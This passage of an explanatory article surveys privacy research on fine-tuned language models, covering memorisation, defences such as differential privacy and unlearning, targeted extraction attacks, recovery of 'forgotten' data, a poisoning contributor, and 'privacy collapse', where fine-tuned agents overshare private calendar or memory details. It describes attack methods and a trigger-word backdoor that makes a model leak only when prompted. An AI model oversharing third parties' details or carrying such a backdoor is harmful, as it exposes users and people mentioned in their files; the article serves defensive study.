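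One solution is to treat all of a person's records as a single unit. Szep and colleagues could not do this because their data did not show which letters belonged to the same patient. This approach would also leave unprotected what other people's records contain about that person. Differential privacy hides who contributed a record, as Szep and colleagues point out, but does not account for whom the record is about. Tom's chat history is an extreme case, since Mira might come up in hundreds of his messages to other people.

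In practice, differential privacy can protect records more than its formula guarantees. Zhao and colleagues used ε = 8 for each record, and the made-up drug names stayed fairly well hidden even when the same record appeared 64 times. That is encouraging, but anyone relying on this extra protection would be relying on a test result rather than a guarantee.

### The four defences on the discharge summaries

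Szep and colleagues compared differential privacy with three other defences, all of which need a list of the personal details in the data or at least some labelled examples.

The first defence is unlearning, which is meant to remove information after fine-tuning. The researchers trained the model to give 6,000 names, 20% of the total, a lower probability after the text that had preceded them. They then tested whether the effect spread to other names.

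Regularisation adds a penalty during training to discourage unwanted behaviour. Here the program alternated between the ordinary objective and a penalty for predicting names, using the same 6,000 names as for unlearning.

For preference training, the researchers made pairs of texts, one with the original names and one with the names masked, and trained the fine-tuned model to prefer the masked version. Developers use similar methods in safety training.

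The table gives the results of the enhanced test. The 1B figures are averages over five runs (three for differential privacy), except those for the original model and regularisation. Each 8B figure comes from one run.

| Training | Quality of follow-up plans, 1B | Names produced, 1B | Names produced, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.523 | 25 | 83 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.719 | 45.6 | 48 |
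| Differential privacy, ε = 6 | 0.701 | 27.3 | 50 |
| Unlearning | 0.700 | 29.0 | 51 |
| Regularisation | 0.677 | 6,841 | Not tested |
| Preference training | 0.721 | 31.0 | 3 |

Before fine-tuning, the 1B model had memorised nothing from these letters but already scored 25, so a defence that gets the count down to 27 has removed nearly everything that fine-tuning added. Szep and colleagues may therefore be too pessimistic in concluding that even the best defences removed only about 40% of direct memorisation in this model. The differences between differential privacy, unlearning and preference training are too small to rank them, given how much the results varied between runs.

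Regularisation failed badly. The model kept producing the same names, so the 6,841 successes involved only 142 different ones. Szep and colleagues blame the conflict between the two training objectives.

For the 8B model, preference training cut the count from 48 to 3, though the quality score fell from 0.739 to 0.701. Differential privacy and unlearning did not help. The results also depended on the test method. When the regular test sampled 32 random continuations per prompt instead of taking the most probable one, the 1B model produced 91 names with differential privacy, compared with 71 after ordinary fine-tuning. Unlearning and preference training reduced the number to 43 and 42. Applying preference training on top of differential privacy did not combine the benefits of both.

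The loss of quality from differential privacy depended heavily on the dataset. The 1B model kept about 91% of the improvement from fine-tuning on the discharge summaries, 84% on the financial texts, and only 46% on the pathology reports, by far the smallest dataset. Noise averages out less with fewer examples, which puts small actors at a disadvantage because they rarely have tens of thousands of records. Training was also unstable. On the discharge summaries, the supposedly stricter setting of ε = 2 produced 43 names in its single run, compared with 30 in a matching run at ε = 6. Wu (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, still describes the loss of quality as substantial, even with LoRA, and *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) adds that the extra computation discourages people from using the method.

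### Hidden information

Unlearning and preference training have a more serious weakness if other people can obtain the weights. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, until the models could recite every detail, then used five unlearning methods to try to remove some of those details.

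Several of these unlearning methods work by making the correct answer less probable. After one of them was applied, a model seemed to have forgotten everything and wrote nonsense when asked for a postcode, but the researchers could still recover most of the data from its output probabilities. Unlearning had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the probability ranking, where they were as easy to find as at the top. Canadian postcodes alternate between letters and digits, so the researchers picked the least probable letter or digit at each position. This recovered nearly 97% of the characters in the "forgotten" postcodes.

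Training the model to answer "I don't know" worked no better. For birth years, the average error was 82% of the maximum when the researchers asked directly, but 3% when they allowed the model to output only digits that could form a plausible year. One method, negative preference optimisation, resisted these simple attacks much better, although a wider search still found traces of the details. The tests covered small numbers of people, only five for postcodes. The same attack recovered nothing from a model that was not trained on the details, so the recovered information must have come from the weights.

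Each method in this experiment differed from those used in Munich, so the Munich versions may be harder to reverse. But a low count in the true-prefix test does not show that a model has lost the information. This matters if a patient has a legal right to have their data erased, though less so if users can only chat with the model, because an attacker needs the probabilities to find the bottom of the ranking.

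Compressing a model may also bring back unlearned information. Unlearning often changes the weights very slightly, and rounding them to 4 bits can cancel those changes. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that this restored more than 80% of the forgotten knowledge in some settings. Hu, Tian and colleagues found that compression alone recovered little private information, although it helped when combined with their other attacks. Someone who unlearns data and then compresses the model for a home computer should at least repeat the test on the compressed model.

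### A better form of regularisation

Regularisation looks more promising in a newer experiment. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) split the training data into two halves and trained a reference model on one of them. They then trained the main model on the other and penalised it whenever it gave a token a higher probability than the reference model did. If both halves contain many patients with broken wrists, both models learn how doctors treat them, and there is no penalty. If Mira's phone number appears only in the main model's half, the reference model can't learn it, so the main model is penalised for learning it.

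This method does not need a list of sensitive details. It reduced memorisation almost to the level of an untrained model on student essays that contained real personal information and on clinical cases with invented patient identifiers, and the model still did nearly as well on its task. Standard techniques against overfitting barely helped, and differential privacy removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. The main drawbacks are that the final model learns from only half the data and that the user needs special training code. The researchers also haven't tested the method against attackers who adapt to it.

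Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found that memorisation kept rising after the model had stopped improving on texts outside the training set, until it had made about ten times as many passes over the data. Higher learning rates and smaller datasets increased memorisation. Stopping training early reduced it, but least for rare details such as phone numbers, because the stopping point depends on performance on the text as a whole, which may still be improving while the model memorises somebody's address.

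### Redaction and rewriting

Redaction means deleting sensitive details, or replacing them with placeholders, before training. It would have been an obvious solution in the Munich experiment, because the model did not need names to plan follow-up care and could not have memorised names that were not in the data. The researchers deliberately left the names in the letters to study the risk.

To find the personal details in the discharge summaries, Szep and colleagues combined search rules for phone numbers, dates and titles with a language model that looked for names. They then used the model again to remove false positives and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the details the automatic steps missed were variants of names those steps had already found. Batan Arachchige and colleagues warn that standard name-finding tools also perform poorly on disguised details and specialised formats.

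Like WeClone's filter, other tools that remove identifiers leave many secrets in place. Zhao and colleagues ran their synthetic records through OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which replaces names, phone numbers, email addresses and home addresses with placeholders. The filter left the made-up drug names in, and models trained on the redacted records generally leaked them about as much as models trained on the originals. This result slightly understates the benefit of redaction, because the test measured the probability the model assigned to the drug name, and a model that had never seen the patient's name could not have learned to connect the two. But other details can still link the drug to the patient. Ronaghi and colleagues mention occupation, place, family relationships and medical history as clues that can survive redaction.

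Zhao and colleagues got better results by having another language model rewrite every record. Simple paraphrases often kept the secret. It worked better to tell the model to replace anything rare or distinctive with a plausible invention. In their example, the patient got a new name, birth date and address, and a common cancer drug replaced the made-up one. Models trained on these records performed almost as well as those trained on the originals and leaked much less. This method gave the best balance between privacy and usefulness of all those compared.

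Rewriting offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and how well it protects the records depends on the model that does it. GPT-5.5 protected the secrets best, but using it means sending the records to OpenAI. An open-weight model with 4 billion weights can do the job on a home computer, with weaker protection. Training on text written by a model can also cause other leaks. In *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*, Akkus, Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned older models on machine-written emails and found that it became easier to extract real email addresses from the models' original training data.

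### What a person without expertise can do

The simplest protection is to keep the model private, so that an attacker would have to steal the adapter or get access to the computer. Publishing the adapter allows attacks like the one on the forgotten postcodes. Szep and colleagues kept all the data inside the hospital's systems and did not release any weights trained on it. Anyone can keep their weights private at no cost, and hospital records often come with a data-use agreement that already forbids sharing the records.

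Most people can also remove names and contact details before training. Free tools such as Presidio catch many of them, and searching for the names of known contacts or patients will find more. For medical notes, a local model can then rewrite the remaining text. Rewriting is much less suitable for a chat clone, because it removes the user's style. Training for fewer passes and at a lower learning rate requires changing only two settings, but neither change is enough on its own.

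Differential privacy is a poor choice for most beginners. The Munich team used free software for it, but they had to increase the learning rate and train on batches of 1,024 letters to get good results. A beginner could easily end up with a useless model. They could also get a working model with a reassuringly low ε that protects single messages but not the friend they wanted to protect. Unlearning and preference training are somewhat easier to run, but the user has to find the sensitive details first. Once they have found them, they can usually just delete them from the data and train again instead.

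A filter can help if other people will talk to the model. Batan Arachchige and colleagues used a second language model to reject questions that seek private details and to redact the answers. This balanced privacy and usefulness better than Presidio did. The filter can run on an open-weight model, so the conversations don't have to be sent to a company. The filter offers no protection against someone who has the adapter and can run it without the filter.

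The user can also try a simple version of the true-prefix test. They pick names, phone numbers or diagnoses from the training data, paste in the text that came just before each one, and see whether the model completes it correctly. Running the same prompts through the original model shows how many of the correct answers could be guesses. If the fine-tuned model gets clearly more of them right, the adapter has memorised private details and the user should not share it. A clean result is weaker evidence, since Szep and colleagues' model leaked more under other prompts and the postcodes in Hu, Tian and colleagues' experiment did not show up in ordinary answers.

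## Attacks that recover details about a named person

In the Munich test, the researchers gave the model part of a real letter and checked whether it could supply the patient's name. Someone who wants to harm a patient is more likely to start with the name and look for the address, phone number or diagnosis.

### Any secret or one person's secret

Researchers call an attack untargeted if it looks for any private text in the training data, and targeted if it looks for details about a chosen person. A targeted attack succeeds only if it links the correct details to that person. An untargeted attack on Tom's clone might produce forty real phone numbers without showing whose they are. A spammer could use that list, but a stalker who wants to reach Mira would still have to work out which one is hers.

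### Invented patients and clients

In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) ran targeted attacks on models fine-tuned on medical and legal conversations. They took real questions and answers from Reddit and gave each questioner an invented name, date of birth, email address and city. They then used a language model to extend the conversations with tasks that need these details, such as drafting an email to the person's doctor. Each invented person appeared in two or three conversations on average. Because the identities were new, the models could only have learned them from the fine-tuning data.

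Furukawa and Oprea made sure that private details appeared in the assistant's answers, because ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to produce only the answers. The Munich researchers had masked the names in theirs. A chat clone or a chatbot that helps patients write letters would generate data more like Furukawa and Oprea's.

The attacker in these tests could see the probability the model gave to each token, but did not have the weights. They always knew the target's name. At the weakest level they knew nothing else. At other levels they also knew one of the following:

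- what a typical conversation in the dataset looks like
- the person's background, such as age, sex, race or profession
- a few keywords about the symptoms or the legal dispute
- a summary of the problem in one or two sentences
- the whole record with the private details removed

### Discounting common answers

A model's most probable answer is often just a common one. To correct for this, Furukawa and Oprea compared two probabilities for each candidate answer C. One came from a prompt about the target, P_t, and the other from a general prompt that named nobody, P_g:

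score(C) = log Pr(C | P_t) − log Pr(C | P_g).

Subtracting the logarithms amounts to dividing the probabilities. Suppose a model gives Chicago a probability of 6% as Mira's city and 5% as an unspecified person's city, a ratio of 1.2. Gainesville gets 2% for Mira and 0.1% for an unspecified person, a ratio of 20. Chicago is more probable, but Gainesville scores higher because the model associates it with Mira in particular.

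The researchers used this score for cities and dates of birth, but not for email addresses, which usually depend on the person's name. They also left New York and Los Angeles out of the results, because the original model, before fine-tuning, suggested them for almost everyone. They ran every attack on the original model as well, for comparison. In the legal conversations, an attacker with only a name and 50 guesses found the right city for 36.0% of people with the fine-tuned model and 30.4% with the original, a difference of 5.6 percentage points.

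Their search method also covered more possible answers than usual, because a correct answer can begin with an unlikely token. Given only a name, it found 15.9% of the email addresses in the medical data within 50 guesses, compared with 10.1% for beam search, a standard method. Earlier tests with simpler methods may therefore have missed details that the models had stored.

### How much the attacker recovered

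The table shows how often the right answer was among 50 guesses for Qwen2.5 7B, an open-weight model, on the medical conversations.

| What the attacker knew | City, before and after fine-tuning | Email address, before and after | Date of birth, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 11.1%, 15.7% | 7.9%, 15.9% | 0%, 0.2% |
| Name and keywords | 12.2%, 19.8% | 11.3%, 21.0% | 0.3%, 0.4% |
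| Name and redacted record | 8.0%, 22.6% | 9.0%, 20.8% | 0%, 2.6% |

Fine-tuning doubled the success rate for email addresses even when the attacker had only a name. The attacker was allowed 50 guesses, which is generous. An attacker can send a message to 50 addresses but learns very little about where someone lives from a list of 50 cities. When the attacker had a name and five guesses, fine-tuning raised the share of email addresses found from 2.5% to 4.6%. With the redacted record, the share rose from 0.7% to 7.4%.

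The attacks almost never recovered dates of birth, because a name gives no clue to them and one wrong digit makes the answer useless. Other arbitrary numbers should be similarly hard to recover, at least when each appears only a few times in the training data.

Knowing more about the target helped somewhat, but an attacker who knew only the name and the general style of the dataset found 22.3% of the cities and 21.1% of the email addresses, about as many as an attacker who had the redacted record. A prompt that resembles the training data seems to make the model more likely to reproduce that data, even if the prompt describes someone else's symptoms. Anyone who has used a clinic's chatbot might be able to write such a prompt.

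Larger models leaked more. When the attacker had a short summary and five guesses, fine-tuning lowered the success rate for email addresses by 0.6 percentage points for a model with 3 billion weights, but raised it by 4.8 points for one with 7 billion and 13.8 points for one with 14 billion. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights leaked much less than Qwen or Llama models of about the same size.

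Furukawa and Oprea also fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model, through Google's service. With only a name and 50 guesses, they found 13.2% of the email addresses, up from 5.5% before fine-tuning. The attack worked even though Google's interface showed them only the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

### Phone numbers in the Enron emails

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) got much higher rates for phone numbers in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*. They used the Enron emails, a set of about 500,000 messages that a US regulator made public, written by employees of a collapsed American energy company. They fine-tuned two small models with LoRA on 14,500 ordinary emails and 2,000 that contained a phone number. Half of the 2,000 appeared once, and the rest appeared two to five times. The researchers gave each model the text that came before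 a number and counted a success only if it produced every digit correctly.

| Times in the training data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The table has no figures for the models before fine-tuning. The Enron emails have been public for more than twenty years, so the models may have already memorized some of the numbers, and others may be easy to predict from the preceding text. But the researchers chose how often to repeat each email, so earlier memorization is unlikely to explain why the rate more than doubled when they used five copies instead of one. Furukawa and Oprea found no consistent effect of repetition, perhaps because their attacker did not have the exact text and had to connect a detail to a name.

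As in the true-prefix test, the attacker already holds the surrounding text, so the results are a better guide to what a model stores than to what a typical attacker would get. They still suggest that a model trained on a person's email archive is likely to learn many of the phone numbers in it, including some that appear only once.

### Whether a record was in the data at all

An attacker can sometimes learn something sensitive about a person without recovering any text. If someone fine-tuned a model on letters from an addiction clinic, an attacker who learns that Mira's letter was among them can infer that she was probably a patient there. Membership inference attacks try to find out whether a given text was in the training data. They work because a model tends to give a higher probability to text it was trained on than to similar text that was not in its training data.

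One well-known method, Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens in a text. A model can predict many of the words in any letter, but it is unlikely to predict the unusual ones unless it was trained on that letter. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports results for several such methods at a fixed false alarm rate of 1%. On a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, Min-K% identified 41% of the training texts in one medical dataset but only 2% in another, which is little better than chance.

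Even at the higher rate, an attacker would make many mistakes. Suppose an insurer holds referral letters for 1,000 customers, and 10 of those letters are also in the clinic's training data. The attack would correctly flag about 4 of the 10, but it would also wrongly flag about 10 of the other 990. Most of the people flagged would never have been to the clinic, though the insurer might treat them as if they had.

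The attacker also needs the text, or something very close to it. A relative, a previous doctor or an insurer may have a copy of Mira's letter, but someone who knows only her name has no text to test.

Al Sahili and colleagues report that membership inference often does little better than chance on a model's original training data. Some earlier successes came from flawed tests in which the training and comparison texts differed so much that a program could tell them apart by counting words, without using the model. Fine-tuned models are more vulnerable, as Du and colleagues also observed.

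An attacker can use the same methods to tell which of the recovered details are real. For the Enron phone numbers, Al Sahili and colleagues compared the probabilities the models gave to correct and incorrect answers. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect number, the correct one had the higher probability about 91% of the time. An attacker could therefore discard many of the wrong numbers without calling any.

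### People who are not in the new dataset

Fine-tuning can also expose people whose details were only in a model's earlier training data. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) first showed this in *The Janus Interface*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service on ten real pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails. The model then gave the correct address for 699 of 1,000 other people. Prompts designed to get around the model's refusals recovered no addresses.

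Chen and colleagues think this works because models forget less than they appear to. They trained a small GPT-2 model on pairs of Enron names and addresses, then on Wikipedia articles until it seemed to have forgotten the addresses. The model's internal representations of the forgotten pairs had changed little in most layers, and the last layer had changed the most. Further training on a few of the real pairs largely reversed the change, even for people not in those examples. Training on made-up pairs worked less well.

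However, many Enron addresses follow a simple pattern based on the employee's name, and ten examples may be enough to teach a model the pattern. The largest GPT-2 model recovered 35.2% of all the addresses after this fine-tuning, but only 3.7% of those outside enron.com. Llama 2 recovered no Enron addresses, probably because Meta had tried to keep sites with a lot of personal information out of its training data. If learning the pattern were enough, Llama 2 should have recovered some too, so it is hard to say how much of GPT-3.5's 70% came from memory.

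Social security numbers provide clearer evidence because nobody can guess them from a username. The attack had a real but small effect, raising the number recovered by the largest GPT-2 model from one to about 34 of 1,618.

The attack also required a few genuine records to train on. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement with a method called ReGap. The attacker has the model generate email addresses for a list of names, then fine-tunes it on the addresses to which it assigns the highest probability, without knowing whether they are correct. Li and colleagues tested this on six models that had learned 3,000 Enron pairs and were then trained on Wikipedia text. The table shows how many of 100 target addresses each model produced.

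| Model | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 23 | 40.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 42 | 63.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 55 | 72.0 |
| OPT 1.3B | 21 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 40 | 53.3 |

The gains range from 6 to 21 percentage points. To check that the models were not just getting better at guessing, Li and colleagues added the same adapters to a version of GPT-2 Medium that had not been trained on the 100 targets. It got 13 right both before and after, while the version trained on them went from 42 to 63. The attack therefore depended on what the model had learned earlier. It still raised the score from 42 to 57.3 when the researchers used only names that were not in the original data.

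The attack has limits. Li and colleagues had derived the names from the addresses, so that alice.smith@ became Alice Smith, which made the links unusually easy to recover. When they paired names with random strings instead, the model produced 1 address out of 100 both before and after the attack. An earlier version of the experiment, using addresses outside enron.com, showed almost no gain. The attack also failed on models treated with negative preference optimisation, the unlearning method that held up best in Hu, Tian and co-workers' tests. One such model went from 71% to 71.3%, and a more heavily treated one stayed at 32%.

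For a small actor, the main lesson is that further training does not reliably delete what a model has learned. Suppose Tom trains a full model on his messages, later trains it on harmless text, and publishes it once it no longer mentions his friends. Someone else might recover some of their details with a little more fine-tuning, particularly details that follow a pattern. It is less clear how often models become vulnerable to this by accident. Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues deliberately trained their models to connect names with private details. Most people who fine-tune a model have no reason to do that, though training an assistant on an address book might come close.

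### A dishonest contributor

Informal groups sometimes pool their data. Members of a patients' forum, for example, might collect their chatbot conversations to train a model to answer questions about their illness. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested whether one dishonest contributor could make such a model reveal what the others had submitted.

The attacker contributes examples in which someone asks for a question on some topic and the assistant supplies one. These look harmless, but they teach the model to write out questions on request, including some from other contributors' data. With 50 such examples among about 5,000 genuine ones, the share of other contributors' questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8% for one model and from 1.9% to 5.9% for another. The effect varied widely across combinations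 of model and dataset. With 100 planted examples, the share rose from 1.2% to 5.5% for one combination, but only from 1.2% to 1.3% for another.

The attacker needed only the model's ordinary text output. The group would also struggle to spot the planted examples. The best of four filters found 39% of them, and most of the examples it flagged had not been planted.

The datasets contained maths and coding questions, so the study does not show how easily a contributor could recover medical conversations or find out who wrote them. The people exposed had all contributed to the same dataset, so the study also does not involve outsiders. In the main tests, the models learned to predict both the questions and the answers. Leakage fell when the researchers trained them to predict only the answers. Any group that pools its data could take this simple precaution, but it does not protect private details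 in the answers.

### Are these attacks realistic?

These experiments used small models, artificial data and attackers who knew a lot. Model size is the weakest of these three reasons to doubt the results, because small actors mostly use small models too, and the larger models leaked more in Furukawa and Oprea's tests.

The artificial data could make the attacks look more or less effective than they would be on real data. Furukawa and Oprea wrote tasks that required the assistant to repeat private details, and such repetition would be less common in many real datasets. But their invented people appeared in only two or three conversations each, while a close friend may come up hundreds of times in a real chat history. Real details are also connected in ways that invented ones are not, so someone who knows where Mira works can rule out most of the cities on a list of 50.

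Strangers may know little more than a person's name, and a name alone added only about two percentage points to the success rate for recovering email addresses with five guesses. But a former partner, relative or colleague often knows the person's age, job and some of their medical history. They are also more likely than strangers to be interested in one particular person.

The attacker's access to the model makes the biggest difference. Many chatbots show only text, and their operators can limit the number of questions or block a suspicious user. Once someone publishes the weights, anyone can see every probability the model assigns, ask as many questions as they like, and fine-tune the model further, as ReGap requires. Having the exact model from before fine-tuning would also make it easier to separate memorised details from common answers. Furukawa and Oprea considered it unrealistic for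 an attacker to have that model, but it is realistic for a published LoRA adapter, such as the one chenyijiu trained on WeChat records, because nobody can use the adapter without the original model. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), researchers likewise had both Llemr, an openly available model fine-tuned on patient records, and the model it was fine-tuned from.

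Publishing the weights therefore gives an attacker most of the technical access these tests assume, but not the background knowledge. Publication may also have legal consequences, because a model that reveals people's details could itself count as personal data.

The biggest gap in the evidence is about diagnoses, the information that would hurt people most if exposed. These experiments recovered cities, email addresses and phone numbers, but none of them started with a patient's name and tried to recover the diagnosis. In Furukawa and Oprea's tests, the attacker already knew the symptoms. A diagnosis might be harder to recover than an email address, because doctors and patients describe the same illness in many ways, or easier, because the attacker could list the likely illnesses and check which one the model associates with the name.

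## How harmless training data makes a model overshare

The leaks described so far all came from the training data, but a fine-tuned model can also leak information it receives after training, such as the entries in a calendar that someone connects to it. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning can make such leaks much more likely, even if the training examples contain no secrets.

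Privacy collapse, as Goel and colleagues call the new effect, exposes whoever uses the model later and anyone mentioned in that user's files, whereas memorisation exposes people in the dataset. The private details are already in the model's prompt, in stored notes from earlier conversations, or in the output of a tool such as an email search, so the model can include them in a message to someone who shouldn't have them without having memorised anything. Redacting the training data does not prevent this, and differential privacy does not guarantee against it, because both protect the people whose records are in the dataset.

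### Two tests of discretion

Goel and colleagues measured the effect with two existing benchmarks. One of them, PrivacyLens (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024), has 493 scenarios built from American privacy rules, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from the public. In each, an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as email) comes across something private during an innocent task. For example, John asks the agent to email his manager, and his calendar shows a lunch with another company's recruiter. Shao and colleagues asked models whether sharing the information would be acceptable, then separately had them write the message. The right answer to the question is always no. The prompt that Goel and colleagues published contains only this question, so their score is the share of scenarios in which the model answered "No".

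The other benchmark, *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), tests what a model does with facts it has stored about a user. It consists of ten invented people, with an average of 147 facts each, and tasks such as writing to a loan officer. For example, a person's mild high blood pressure belongs in a message to their doctor but not in one to their financial adviser. GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task three times, answering as someone strict, then moderate, then relaxed about privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels that were the same all three times. Goel and colleagues used 100 of these scenarios and had the smaller GPT-5 nano judge whether a message leaked anything.

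### The office-assistant experiment

For the main experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote two answers to each of 3,000 requests to an office assistant. Both answers completed the task. In the control version, the assistant asked before using private files or messages from elsewhere, and in the "helpful" version it used whatever it could access. When one user asks about their last appointment, for example, both versions give the doctor's name and the time. The helpful version also mentions that the user had been discussing back pain and that it has found articles on the subject.

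Goel and colleagues fine-tuned six models on each version. The table shows how often the models answered PrivacyLens questions correctly.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After control data | After helpful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 91.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.5% | 82.0% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 79.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.2% | 82.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5% | 65.8% | 39.6% |
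| Llama 3 8B | 72.4% | 62.0% | 24.6% |

The researchers report relative drops, meaning the fall divided by the original score. For GPT-4o mini, this is (84.18 − 1.56) / 84.18, or 98.1%. They report an average drop for the helpful data of 70.2% on PrivacyLens and about 15% on CIMemories. They put the drop for the control data, which has cautious answers, at under 1.5%, but this contradicts their detailed figures, in which three of the six models lost between 14% and 17% of their score. Every model still lost much more after training on the helpful data than on the control data.

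The prompt that produced the helpful answers asked GPT-4o mini for a "boundary-crossing response" presented as personalisation or efficiency, and for a description of the privacy norm the response violated. So the models did learn to use private information without permission. But an example like the one about back pain did not teach them to share it with third parties, because the information only went back to its owner.

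The yes-or-no format may make the collapse look more complete than it is. A model that had lost all ability to judge privacy and guessed would score about 50%. A score of 1.6% means GPT-4o mini answered "Yes" almost every time, which could partly reflect a general tendency to agree. The test has no scenarios where "Yes" is correct, so it can't distinguish that tendency from a loss of privacy judgment.

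Models' answers to such questions also predict their behaviour poorly. In Shao and colleagues' original tests, GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions correctly but leaked the information in 26% of the messages it wrote. A reminder about privacy raised Llama 3 8B's score on the questions from 31% to 72%, but its leakage rate fell only from 21.3% to 20.5%. The CIMemories result probably better reflects what users would experience, because the models there had to write actual messages.

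One of those messages asked a team leader for a different project. The original GPT-4.1 mentioned changes to the user's work schedule. The helpful version referred to "the licensing situation", meaning the user's suspended professional licence. Goel and colleagues found that 74.2% of the helpful version's leaks involved stored personal details that the task didn't require, mostly home addresses. The rest were medical or legal details in messages to people who had a good reason to hear from the user but didn't need to know that much.

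### Ordinary conversations

The results on existing datasets matter more for small actors, because nobody designed those datasets to cross boundaries. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from each dataset. The table shows the relative drop on PrivacyLens.

| Training data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic conversations | 24.3% | 20.4% |
| The same, with the user's age, job and so on | 33.3% | 22.1% |
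| The same, with finances as well | 28.5% | 24.2% |
| Customer support | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Code that prints its internal variables | 20.2% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems lowered the score by only 1.7%, so fine-tuning does not always have this effect. For GPT-4o mini, the empathetic conversations would lower the share of correct answers from 84% to about 64%. The results for GPT-4.1 mini are harder to interpret because the cautious office data also lowered that model's score, by 14%.

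For the second and third rows, the researchers put an invented profile before each conversation. One describes a 67-year-old nurse in Milwaukee, including his salary, paid-off house and retirement savings, and the conversation that follows is about a failed diet. The assistant never mentions the profile. Goel and colleagues suspect that its presence trains the model to treat personal information as normal background. The evidence is suggestive but uneven, since adding finances made the drop larger for one model and smaller for the other. This question matters to small actors because the training data for a chat clone can include such details too. WeClone, for example, has an option to add the speakers' relationship.

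The code result is the strangest, because programs that print their variables have nothing to do with people. Goel and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general tendency to reveal whatever information is available, but they did not test this explanation directly.

The researchers found no significant loss of privacy on either benchmark when they put up to 256 examples of proactive, context-heavy assistance in a model's prompt instead of training on them. A clone that uses retrieval therefore seems to avoid this particular problem.

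### A companion with access to a calendar

Suppose Tom fine-tunes a companion chatbot on the most comforting messages he has sent to friends, after removing every name and medical detail. His sister Ana likes it and talks to it most evenings. After a few months she connects it to her calendar and email to help with appointments. One day she asks it to tell her manager that she can't make Tuesday morning's meeting and to suggest another time.

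| Tuesday in Ana's calendar | What her manager needs to know |
|---|---|
| 10:00, fertility clinic | Ana is busy |
| 13:00, lunch with Mira after her scan | Ana is busy |
| 15:00, nothing | Ana is free |

A discreet message would only propose three o'clock. An oversharing one might explain that Ana is nervous about her appointment at the fertility clinic and has promised to look after Mira following a scan, so three o'clock would be kinder. This message is warm and accurate, much like the ones Tom chose for training, but it tells Ana's employer that she may be planning a pregnancy. It also exposes Mira, who has never used the companion and whose details Tom had removed from the dataset. Searching the adapter for memorised secrets would not reveal either appointment.

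Even a small tendency to overshare adds up. If the companion reveals a given fact with probability p in each message, the chance that it does so at least once in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a 1% chance of oversharing in each message, the chance that it overshares at least once in 20 messages is about 18%. At 5% per message, it is 64%. These rates are invented, but Mireshghallah and colleagues found that leaks also accumulated in GPT-5 without any fine-tuning. It had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When they ran each task five times, the figure reached 25.1%.

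Ana's manager might also write back to ask whether everything is all right. In *LifeSide* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, the rate of privacy violations approached 50% when someone pressed the companions for more information. Those companions had this weakness without Tom's fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues did not test a companion connected to a real calendar, but their results suggest that training on emotional conversations could make the weakness worse.

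### Why standard tests miss it

People who check a fine-tuned model usually test whether it still works and still refuses harmful requests. Goel and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the models trained on empathetic conversations and customer support. On AgentHarm, which gives agents openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, scores changed by at most 2%. Scores on a test of common-sense knowledge stayed the same or improved.

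A test like AgentHarm can't detect the problem, because nobody in Ana's case asks for anything harmful. The model should carry out her request, but it does harm by adding a sentence she didn't ask for. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, but that is a separate failure. WeClone's built-in test of everyday questions would miss the oversharing too.

A model that someone else trained may pass a privacy test and still overshare. Goel and colleagues mixed the two kinds of office data so that the assistant was careless only when the prompt began with a trigger word. The resulting models did well on PrivacyLens without the word and leaked more with it. A person who downloads such a model has no practical way to guess the trigger.

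### Where in the network the change occurs

Goel and colleagues then examined the internal states of Llama 3 8B, which processes text in 32 successive layers. For 50 PrivacyLens scenarios, they decoded the model's state after each layer as if that layer were the last, and compared the probabilities of the private and the leaky answer. In the original model, the two probabilities were close through the early layers, and the private answer became much more likely near the end. In the version trained on the helpful data, the probabilities stayed close for most of the network, and the leaky answer became more likely in the last layers.

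They also calculated a "privacy direction" for each layer:

v = (average activation for private answers) − (average activation for leaky answers).

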